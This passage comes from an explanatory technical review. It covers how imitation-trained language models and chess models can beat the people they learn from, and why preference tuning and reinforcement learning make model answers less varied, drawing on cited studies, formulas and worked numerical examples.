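Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors added, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player with such errors. They looked for support in the variety of the players' moves. For positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they calculated the entropy of the moves (how evenly the choices are spread) and divided it by its maximum for the number of legal moves. Variety was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

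That ordering agrees with their explanation but is weak evidence for it. It comes from only three datasets, and the measure covers mostly openings and endgames because nearly all middlegame positions are unique. Varied moves also don't necessarily mean varied mistakes. Alternatively, a network of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much above 1500 whoever it learns from. Training the same network on stronger players would help separate the two explanations.

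ChessFormer's low-temperature play also only approximates a vote on moves, because the model writes each move one character at a time. Suppose the best move in the earlier example is a pawn move with 40% support, and the six mistakes are all knight moves. Knight moves begin with "N" in chess notation, so "N" has 60% of the probability for the first character, and a model that always takes the most probable character writes a knight move. The same thing can happen with sentences. Sampling many complete answers and choosing the most common one avoids this problem.

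The team found that low temperature also helped outside chess. Language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered reading questions better at lower temperatures. In a simulation, five artificial experts labelled data with noisy versions of the correct rule. A simple model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low.

### Contributors who know different things

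The proof that a faithful copy can't outperform the people it learned from assumes that everybody answers the same questions equally often. But in ordinary text, lawyers write more about law than other people do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its contributors. Skill denoising is the voting effect. Skill selection means taking each kind of answer from the people who are good at it, and skill generalisation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them had.

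A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each would score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copied the text faithfully would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% at temperature 1. It would beat both of them without taking a majority vote among their answers. If each wrote half the text in each field, the model would score 60%, and if each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field, it would score 42%.

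For two contributors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence at temperature 1 requires

average over questions of [ (score of a − score of b) × (share written by a − share written by b) ] > 0

So the better contributor on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This condition is not sufficient, however. Suppose the lawyer is right 90% of the time in both fields and writes 80% of the law and half of the cryptography. The cryptographer writes the rest and is right 95% of the time on cryptography and 20% on law. The average is still positive, at 0.21, but the model scores 84%, below the lawyer's 90%.

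To test these routes, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have already seen them. Artificial experts wrote paragraphs of these facts, and the team trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the paragraphs.

In the denoising test, each expert had a random 20% of the facts right and a corrupted version of the rest. The model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always returned its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

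To test selection, the team divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. An expert with accuracy s in an area wrote down each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never wrote about areas where they had everything wrong, and at α = 0.8 they wrote down a fifth of the facts in those areas. Even when each expert had only 1% of all facts right, a model trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, and its accuracy rose with α. But the experts' errors were random, so denoising may account for part of the gain. A stricter test would give all the non-experts the same misconceptions.

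Selection makes a model's answers worse when the people who write most about a subject know least about it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives conspiracy theories and astrology as likely cases. A model asked about the character of Virgos will tend to answer like an astrologer, because astrologers wrote most of the text on the question.

### Answers that no contributor had

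Cunningham's essay uses a small economic model of imitation to show how a computer can answer a question that none of the people it learned from could. A question consists of features, each +1 or −1, and the true answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a hidden weight. People learn about the weights from questions whose answers they have seen, and the computer learns from people's written answers.

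Suppose there are three features and the hidden weights are 5, 2 and 1. Two people have both seen that (+1, +1, +1) gives 8. One has also seen that (+1, −1, +1) gives 4, and can work out that the second weight is 2. The other has also seen that (+1, +1, −1) gives 6, and can work out that the third weight is 1. Neither can be sure what (+1, −1, −1) gives. A model that learns from both can subtract both differences, 4 and 2, from 8 to get the correct answer, 2.

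The example depends on people writing down only what they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if both people also recorded guesses about every other question, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person had seen answered.

Real language models do poorly at this kind of combination. Abreu and colleagues tested it with two-step facts, such as the capital of the country where a certain person was born, when one expert knew the birthplace and another knew the capital. They trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that lay within one expert's knowledge. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but got only 34% right on two-step facts that required combining two experts' knowledge. A simple shortcut based on which words occur together got 20%. Writing the single facts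 in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection. Once the model has written down the country, each remaining step is a question that some expert could answer.

Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". The weakest is a smaller error than the average person's. In the earlier example, where 100 people's answers average 19 and the correct answer is 20, the people's average squared error is 130, and the squared error of their mean answer is 1. A model that returns the mean meets this standard, but it doesn't meet the stronger standard of transcendence, because 30 of the people were exactly right. The strongest standard is to beat, on every question, the person who is best at that question. In Cunningham's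 analysis, averaging out noise and combining specialists don't meet it.

Cunningham's essay describes two further ways a model might outperform the people it learned from. First, a model may generalise better than people do from the same observations because it starts from different assumptions. For example, it might learn a cycle in old astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Getting at that knowledge would require the right prompt. If asked where Venus will be, the model would tend to answer as an astronomer would, but if given the beginning of an observation report, it would tend to predict the observation itself. In 2023 Cunningham had no clear example of a language model beating people through better assumptions. Second, a model might draw on people's tacit knowledge, since people can often recognise good writing that they could not produce. This requires searching for outputs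 that people would rate highly, as well as predicting what they write.

### Chess models that try to play like people

The chess engine Maia is designed to play like people at a given skill level, not to outperform them. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, it can imitate any rating level on Lichess from 600 to 2600. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. Its network design is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' similarly named model. They trained Maia-3 on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, with all skill levels equally represented, and gave it both players' ratings and the last few board positions. Its top prediction matches the human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026), a separate project that builds on Maia-3, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

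A perfect model of human players would not score 100% on this measure either. In the first example position, the best possible prediction matches only 40% of players. The measure also checks only the top prediction, so it can't show whether the other probabilities are right. A program that always plays its top prediction is in effect choosing by vote, like the committee, so it is likely to be stronger than the players it imitates.

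Sampling at temperature 1 should remove that advantage. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested this with Allie, a model trained on 91 million human games. In a study with 2,412 human players, Allie sampled its moves at temperature 1, with its rating set to match its opponent's. Against players rated 1100 it performed at 1134, close to their level, but against players rated 2500 it performed at only 2136. Setting the rating to 2500 and always playing the top move raised this to 2260, so removing random errors closed only about a third of the gap.

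Adding search closed the rest of the gap. The program looked ahead through possible continuations, searching longer where it predicted that a person would stop to think. Its performance rating against the 2500-rated players rose to 2528, although it had learned to judge moves and positions only from human games. Strong players probably calculate further ahead than the network can in a single prediction. So a model trained to imitate people can beat weak players by leaving out their slips and still fall short of strong players, whose skill is harder to copy.

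### Where rewards take over

Denoising, selection and generalisation work only if somebody finds the right answer at least some of the time, or if different people hold parts of it. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results give no evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Imitation alone doesn't explain a skill that no contributor had even in part, except possibly when a model finds a pattern in recorded observations that nobody had noticed.

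Chess programs get past this limit by learning from results. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, starts from a random network and improves by playing against itself, without human games. Monroe and colleagues trained the network design behind Maia-3 on Leela's games instead of people's. Using the resulting network, Leela played far above any human level and won several computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Maia-3 has the same design but predicts human moves, so the difference comes from the games each network was trained on.

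Language models usually combine the two kinds of training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this combination in *Select and Improve*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps. These are easiest to solve forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, and these are easiest to solve backwards. They first trained models on written solutions that were all forwards, all backwards, or a random mixture. Each model solved about 80% of short problems.

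Krishnamurthy and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The mixed model rose to at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem. Lowering the temperature could not have achieved this, since it favours the more common method and the two were equally common in the training data. Rewards also made the existing methods more reliable when the practice problems were harder than the earlier ones, but the researchers saw no new method emerge.

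*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar dependence on what a model has already learned. In its test, models had to combine facts stored during training with new facts in the prompt. Models trained directly on worked examples of the combined task scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, but only in models that had first mastered each component skill separately.

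Researchers disagree about how far rewards can take language models beyond recombining what they have already learned. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made models more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but the base model often did better when both had very many attempts. This suggests that the training sharpened what the base model could already do. In other experiments the paper cites, models learned to combine skills in new ways.

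The arithmetic experiment used one small model and at most 1,000 training steps, so it can show how rewards work but not how far their effects go. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models by the standard they are trained against: those trained on human judgement rarely exceed people, while recent ones trained against the real world can extend human knowledge.

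## Why does preference tuning make a model's answers less varied?

Imitation training compares a model with everything people wrote, so dropping the rarer answers raises its loss. Preference tuning scores answers one at a time, so a model can score well by giving the same good answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before preference tuning. This penalty keeps the model close to ordinary language and should also preserve some variety.

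### The target behind the reward

Write P(x) for the reference model's probability of answer x, Q(x) for its probability under the model in training, and r(x) for its reward. Training then maximises

J(Q) = average reward of answers drawn from Q − β × D(Q‖P)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and D(Q‖P) is the reverse KL divergence. As a single sum, the objective is

J(Q) = Σₓ Q(x) × [ r(x) − β × log( Q(x) / P(x) ) ]

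Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(x)/β) and divide by a constant Z that makes the results add up to 1:

Q*(x) = P(x) × exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

Solving this for r(x) and putting the result into the sum gives

J(Q) = β × log Z − β × D(Q‖Q*)

The first term is the same for every model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when Q equals Q*. A perfectly trained model is therefore still a copy, but of the reference model reweighted by the reward. DPO's target distribution has the same form.

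Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

Q*(a) / Q*(b) = P(a) / P(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

A reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies their odds by 2.7 if β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.01. The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If two answers have equal rewards, their odds stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

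Suppose the model answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a judge gives B a reward of 0.6 and the other two 0.5. At a β of 0.1, the best possible model answers A 33%, B 54% and C 13% of the time. A is still two and a half times as likely as C, because the judge scored them equally. At a β of 0.01, the best possible model answers B 99.99% of the time, although the judge scored B only 0.1 higher than the others.

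### When collapse is the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective often has a narrow solution "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization". If so, mode collapse can occur without the training faults that researchers have often blamed for it, such as too little exploration. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one, rewards differ a little and β is small, so the best-scoring answer takes nearly all the probability, as B does above. They call a β of 0.001 common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better-scoring answer by more than 10⁴³.

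The other case is typical of RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. A correct answer that the reference model seldom gives then stays just as rare relative to the common correct ones. Lowering β doesn't help, because the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers no longer depends on β.

Whether this second case counts as collapse depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Compared with the reference model, though, the correct answers are just as varied, because equal rewards leave their relative odds unchanged. Equal rewards can therefore explain why reinforcement learning fails to add variety, but not why it reduces variety.

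One of the team's experiments points to a further cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Under the formula, equal rewards should leave the starting model's odds unchanged. Unless that model almost never wrote 2, the runs that settled on 1 went well past the optimum, and any run that settled on 2 moved against the starting model's preference. The training process must have contributed to the loss of variety beyond what the objective requires.

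### Why a forward penalty need not help

Forward KL penalises a model for leaving things out, so an obvious remedy is to replace D(Q‖P) with D(P‖Q) in the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case too:

Q*(x) = β × P(x) / ( Λ − r(x) )

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they again keep their reference odds. An answer whose reward is close to Λ has a small denominator, so its probability is large.

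| Best possible model | A (reward 0.5) | B (reward 0.6) | C (reward 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reverse penalty, β = 0.1 | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| Forward penalty, β = 0.1 | 32% | 55% | 13% |
| Reverse penalty, β = 0.01 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| Forward penalty, β = 0.01 | 5% | 93% | 2% |

The forward penalty is gentler at a β of 0.01, but B still takes most of the probability. Dropping an answer completely would make the penalty infinite, but making it rare increases the penalty only slightly. Cutting A from 50% to 5% adds about 0.012 to the penalty (0.01 × 0.5 × ln 10), while giving that 45% to B adds 0.045 to the average reward.

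The forward KL penalty encourages the model to cover the reference model's distribution, not the target distribution, which also depends on the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, following the gradient of the penalised reward is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed distribution.

### Changing the target

If the target is the problem, one can change the reward until the target looks right. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which leaves poor answers alone and gives every answer whose reward reaches a chosen threshold the new reward

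r(z) + β × [ log P(z) − log P(x) ]

The anchor z is the good answer to which the reference model assigns the highest probability. Substituting this reward into the formula for Q* cancels P(x), so every good answer gets the same probability. Suppose the reference model makes one correct answer four times as likely as another, and β is 0.01. MARA adds 0.01 × ln 4, or about 0.014, to the reward of the rarer one, and the target becomes an even split. In practice the method works on batches of sampled answers, so it can't make an answer more likely if the model never produces it.

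With MARA, many runs of the 1-or-2 task produced the two numbers almost equally often, under either kind of penalty. The gains in ordinary chat were less clear. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt before training and about 3.9 after training with two standard methods. With MARA, it gave 4.1 under the reverse penalty and 4.6 under the forward one. The standard errors are around 0.25, so only the 4.6 is noticeably higher. On a measure of differences in meaning, every trained model was less varied than the starting one, including those trained with MARA.

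An even split is useful for brainstorming or for designing molecules, which the team also tried, but it doesn't copy people faithfully if 80% of them would give one good answer and 20% another. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another method that pushes correct answers towards equal probability, and that method has the same problem.

### The case against reverse KL

Other researchers blame the direction of the divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call the standard reverse KL penalty a primary cause of diversity loss in RLVR, because its mode-seeking nature "theoretically forces the policy to converge on a single high-probability solution". This contradicts GX-Chen and colleagues. The theoretical claim is too strong, because reverse KL forces a model to choose one peak only if the model is too limited to represent them all, as in the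 obstacle example.

The experiments of Li and colleagues are harder to dismiss. Their method beat a standard one both on single attempts and on the chance of at least one success in many attempts. But it changes more than the direction of the penalty. Before training, the team samples answers from the starting model to separate the problems it almost always solves from the harder ones. On the harder problems, the method uses rewards and no KL penalty. On the others, it uses no reward, and the model rehearses stored correct answers from the starting model through ordinary imitation training. The results are good evidence for rehearsal, but they don't show that a forward penalty would help when combined with a reward on the same problem.

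*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also traces the problem to reverse KL. In its derivation, however, standard training without an entropy bonus corresponds to a target that puts all probability on the highest-reward answer, so even a model that matched the target perfectly would give only one answer. The proposed method instead uses a target that spreads probability over a batch of answers according to their rewards, and it matches that target by squared error rather than KL. On hard puzzles such as route planning, its average solution quality was 43.9%, against 40.1% for standard training, but the new target may have contributed as much to this improvement as the new divergence.

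In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping the target fixed and changing only the divergence. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The target was the reference model's output with the incorrect proofs removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. Among models trained with a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL, those near the reverse end were the most likely to succeed on the first attempt, while those near the forward end proved the most theorems at least once in 256 attempts. So the direction of the divergence matters for a real network, even when the target itself contains varied answers.

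*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains how this can happen. When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, Q* approaches this filtered target as β falls towards zero. A real network can't match the target exactly, because it always gives wrong answers some probability. As β falls, those errors count more and more against a model, relative to a lack of variety.

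Dymetman's example has five possible answers, three of them correct, and the filtered target gives the correct ones probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model stays close to these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% on a single correct answer. The second model's reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is about 0.78 × β larger, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. If a network can more easily be trained to be reliable at one solution than at all of them, a small β will push it towards one.

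GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that a forward penalty doesn't make a narrow target more varied, and Kruszewski and colleagues are right that an imperfect network may still give narrow answers when its target is varied. The two positions have also moved closer together. In the revised abstract of their paper, now called *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues say that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

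In practice, no single penalty works best everywhere. In the tests in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken, remove or replace the penalty and notes that they can widen the range of solutions but often make training unstable or lower the success rate on the first attempt.

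Making the penalty stronger does not reliably help. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a small model with a penalty strength (β) of 0.3. On one planning task, the model stayed about as varied as it had been at the start (0.93 against 0.91 on the paper's scale) and found a correct answer within eight attempts 83% of the time. On a mathematical task with the same β, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that had the model rehearse its own verified solutions.

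### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward in preference tuning reflects people's judgements, which may themselves favour some answers for being ordinary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after its method of prompting for more varied answers. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to find easily read text more truthful.

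Their model of the reward is

r(x) = r_true(x) + α × log P(x) + ε

where r_true is how good the answer really is, P(x) is its probability under a base model, and ε is a noise term that is the same for all answers to a given prompt. The log-probability stands in for familiarity. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07.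 Moving an answer from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of being preferred by 17 to 19 percentage points.

Four other preference datasets showed the same tendency. Depending on the dataset and the base model, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 rather than people judged the answers.

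Even in the matched pairs, raters may have found typical answers more helpful because they were clearer or more complete, rather than because they were familiar. A clear answer is probably easier for a base model to predict than a muddled one, so α may partly reflect real quality even when two answers have equal correctness ratings.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum shows what the bias does:

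1. The optimum is proportional to P(x) × exp( [ r_true(x) + α × log P(x) + ε ] / β ).
2. The noise term multiplies every answer to the prompt by the same amount, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. Since exp( (α/β) × log P(x) ) equals P(x) to the power α/β, the optimum is proportional to P(x)^γ × exp( r_true(x) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them the target is the reference model with each probability raised to the power γ. This sharpens the distribution, like lowering the temperature to 1/γ for whole answers rather than token by token. Without the bias, equally good answers would have kept the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

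Suppose a base model has four equally good jokes about coffee, and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the base model's. It tells the jokes 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time, and the chance of hearing the same joke twice in a row rises from 30% to 49%. At a γ of 10, the first joke would take about 95%. This can happen even if no rater thinks the first joke is funnier, because a slight preference for the familiar is enough if β is small.

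The published estimates of α can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability *per token*, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale becomes 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. This makes γ about 1.06 at a β of 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, and about 1.6 at a β of 0.01. Using 0.57 directly would give 6.7 and 58 respectively. The test is therefore much better evidence that the bias exists than that it causes any particular amount of collapse.

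Developers often use language models as raters, so it matters whether post-training makes the models prefer predictable writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from base model to preference tuning. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. The stories became more predictable with training, but when the researchers asked which story was better, the models' preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so a shift of up to five points is still possible on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

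No human raters took part, so this doesn't contradict typicality bias in people. But raters' tastes can't be the whole explanation, because in both model families the stories became more predictable to an outside model almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any preference pairs.

### Effects of limited data and of training itself

A narrow optimum and biased ratings would both reduce variety even with perfect training and unlimited data. Real training also introduces errors, which can increase or reduce variety.

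Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study this for SFT. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is Σ p² for a distribution p. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and small samples of data produce a model that splits 60/40 half the time and 40/60 the other half. These models are right on average, but two answers from any one of them match 52% of the time instead of 50%. In general, if b is the average error in each probability over many repeated trainings, the average collision probability of the trained models is

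Σ p² + variance between trainings + Σ b² + 2 × Σ p × b

The variance and Σ b² always add repetition. The last term can be negative, for example when the starting model spreads its probability over answers that people rarely give. The trained model can then be too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues found that models can be either more or less varied than people. Before fine-tuning on survey answers, three of four chat models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents. On programming problems, the models' solutions ranged from less alike than people's to more alike. With enough human examples, the models came close to the human level of variety in both settings. The researchers also prove that the gap in collision probability (the chance that two answers match) can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from the people to the model, so the gap must vanish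 as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) approaches its ideal. More preference data doesn't guarantee this, because the preference objective itself narrows the answers, however much data there is.

The way reinforcement learning reaches its goal can also reduce variety. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse training that maximises the average reward with no penalty. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. They show that the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

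d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. Training strengthens each answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for the first correct answer and 0.10 for the second. The first pulls further ahead, although both earn the same reward, because the model produces it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink.

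This loop could explain why the 1-or-2 runs ended on a single number. It differs from the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues derive because the narrowing comes from the path training takes, not from the objective. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same average reward.

Sinha and colleagues prove the collapse only for plain gradient ascent on the scores that a network converts into probabilities, though they call it inevitable with any optimisation algorithm. An alternative, the natural gradient, changes each answer's probability at a relative rate that depends only on that answer's advantage, so it doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded answers. A KL penalty also pulls those odds back towards the reference model's. DPO in its usual form learns from a fixed set of judged pairs instead of the model's own fresh samples, so this loop can't explain any variety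 lost there.

The proposed correction divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so common outcomes no longer have an advantage. Training then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 get probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. On a grid with four equally good regions, standard training found only one, while the corrected version found all four. The method estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a batch of samples. This is easy for squares on a grid, but for jokes or essays someone first has to decide when two texts count as the same outcome.

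## How much variety is lost, at which stage, and can it be recovered?

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety in 13 Olmo 3 models from different stages of training, each with 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included school mathematics, programming, news summaries, stories and contested questions of value. Every model answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6.

To measure how much the 16 answers differed in meaning, the team used a separate model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between pairs of embeddings is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. It was 0.32 for the base model, and 0.12 and 0.11 for the two finished assistants.

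The table shows three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
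| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of variety in both assistant lines, even though it is imitation training, which rewards a faithful copy. This is probably because a faithful copy of narrow data is also narrow, and Think's examples came from only two language models.

The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Training on examples from a wider set of sources raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This makes the two lines an imperfect comparison of the two datasets, because retraining a narrowed model may restore some variety whatever the new data look like.

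*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence about the data from a controlled experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The models that fitted their fine-tuning data most closely were also the least varied. That may explain a pattern the researchers saw in the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the post-trained versions, the larger models usually wrote less varied stories.

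DPO removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left by then. In Tulu 3, another family with published intermediate models, SFT and DPO both greatly reduced variety. In their work on typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems. On their scale, variety fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO.

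RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but it also changed much less in other ways. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The amount of variety kept also depended on the type of reward, with 99% left after rewards for following instructions about format and 88% after rewards for working code. RLVR also reduced variety when it came after the other stages. In Instruct, that single step removed 37% of the base model's variety on school mathematics.

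Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was making Think's answers similar to each other. When they switched the reasoning off, the final answers stayed just as similar, while accuracy dropped by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on one set of programming problems.

### Removing mistakes and narrowing good answers

Some of the lost variety is not worth recovering because it consisted of errors. A base model that gets half its sums wrong in a dozen different ways, for example, gives more varied answers than a model that gets them all right.

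Suppose a base model solves a problem half the time, using each of two methods equally often, and its wrong answers are all different. Two of its answers then differ 87.5% of the time, and two of its correct answers differ 50% of the time. If training removes the mistakes and leaves the methods alone, both figures become 50%. Overall variety has fallen, but no good answer has disappeared. If training also eliminates one of the methods, both figures fall to zero. Variety has then dropped by 87.5 points overall and by 50 points among correct answers, so 57% of the loss is a loss of variety among correct answers.

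Karouzos and colleagues made this calculation with embedding distances on six tasks whose answers a program can check. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost variety on instructions about format, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Post-training therefore removes mostly useful variety on some tasks and mostly errors on others.

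A model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 8 or 32 attempts doesn't show how many methods it can use, because a model with one reliable method can score as well as a model with five. Researchers still often take this score as evidence that a model's variety has survived. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that, starting from the same model, one post-training method increased variety and another reduced it, but the score did not reveal this difference.

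Lost variety also weakens majority voting. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between two models that were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting raised the accuracy of the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics by 15 points and that of Think with its reasoning switched off by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, as it would in a chess position where most players fall for the same trap.

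Variety fell even in stories, which have no wrong answers to remove. One measure counts how many really different texts a set contains. For sets of 16 stories per prompt, it gave 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished assistants. A language model used as a judge chose the assistants' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, which was trained with rewards unrelated to fiction, kept the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

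Stories can get better and more alike at once because the judge, like the reward in preference tuning, scores each answer on its own and so never penalises repetition between answers. The repetition is also easy to miss because the wording varies. Think's stories had much higher lexical variety than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23), but they were closer to each other in meaning (a distance of 0.20 against 0.54). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model continued the words "Without a goodbye" three times, and each time a woman called Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold.

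The Think line lost the most variety on TruthfulQA (79%) and PRISM (78%), a collection of conversations that includes contested questions of value. Narrowing could matter most on such questions, but embedding distances don't show which opinions went missing. Think's answers on PRISM still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or just inconsistency.

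### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

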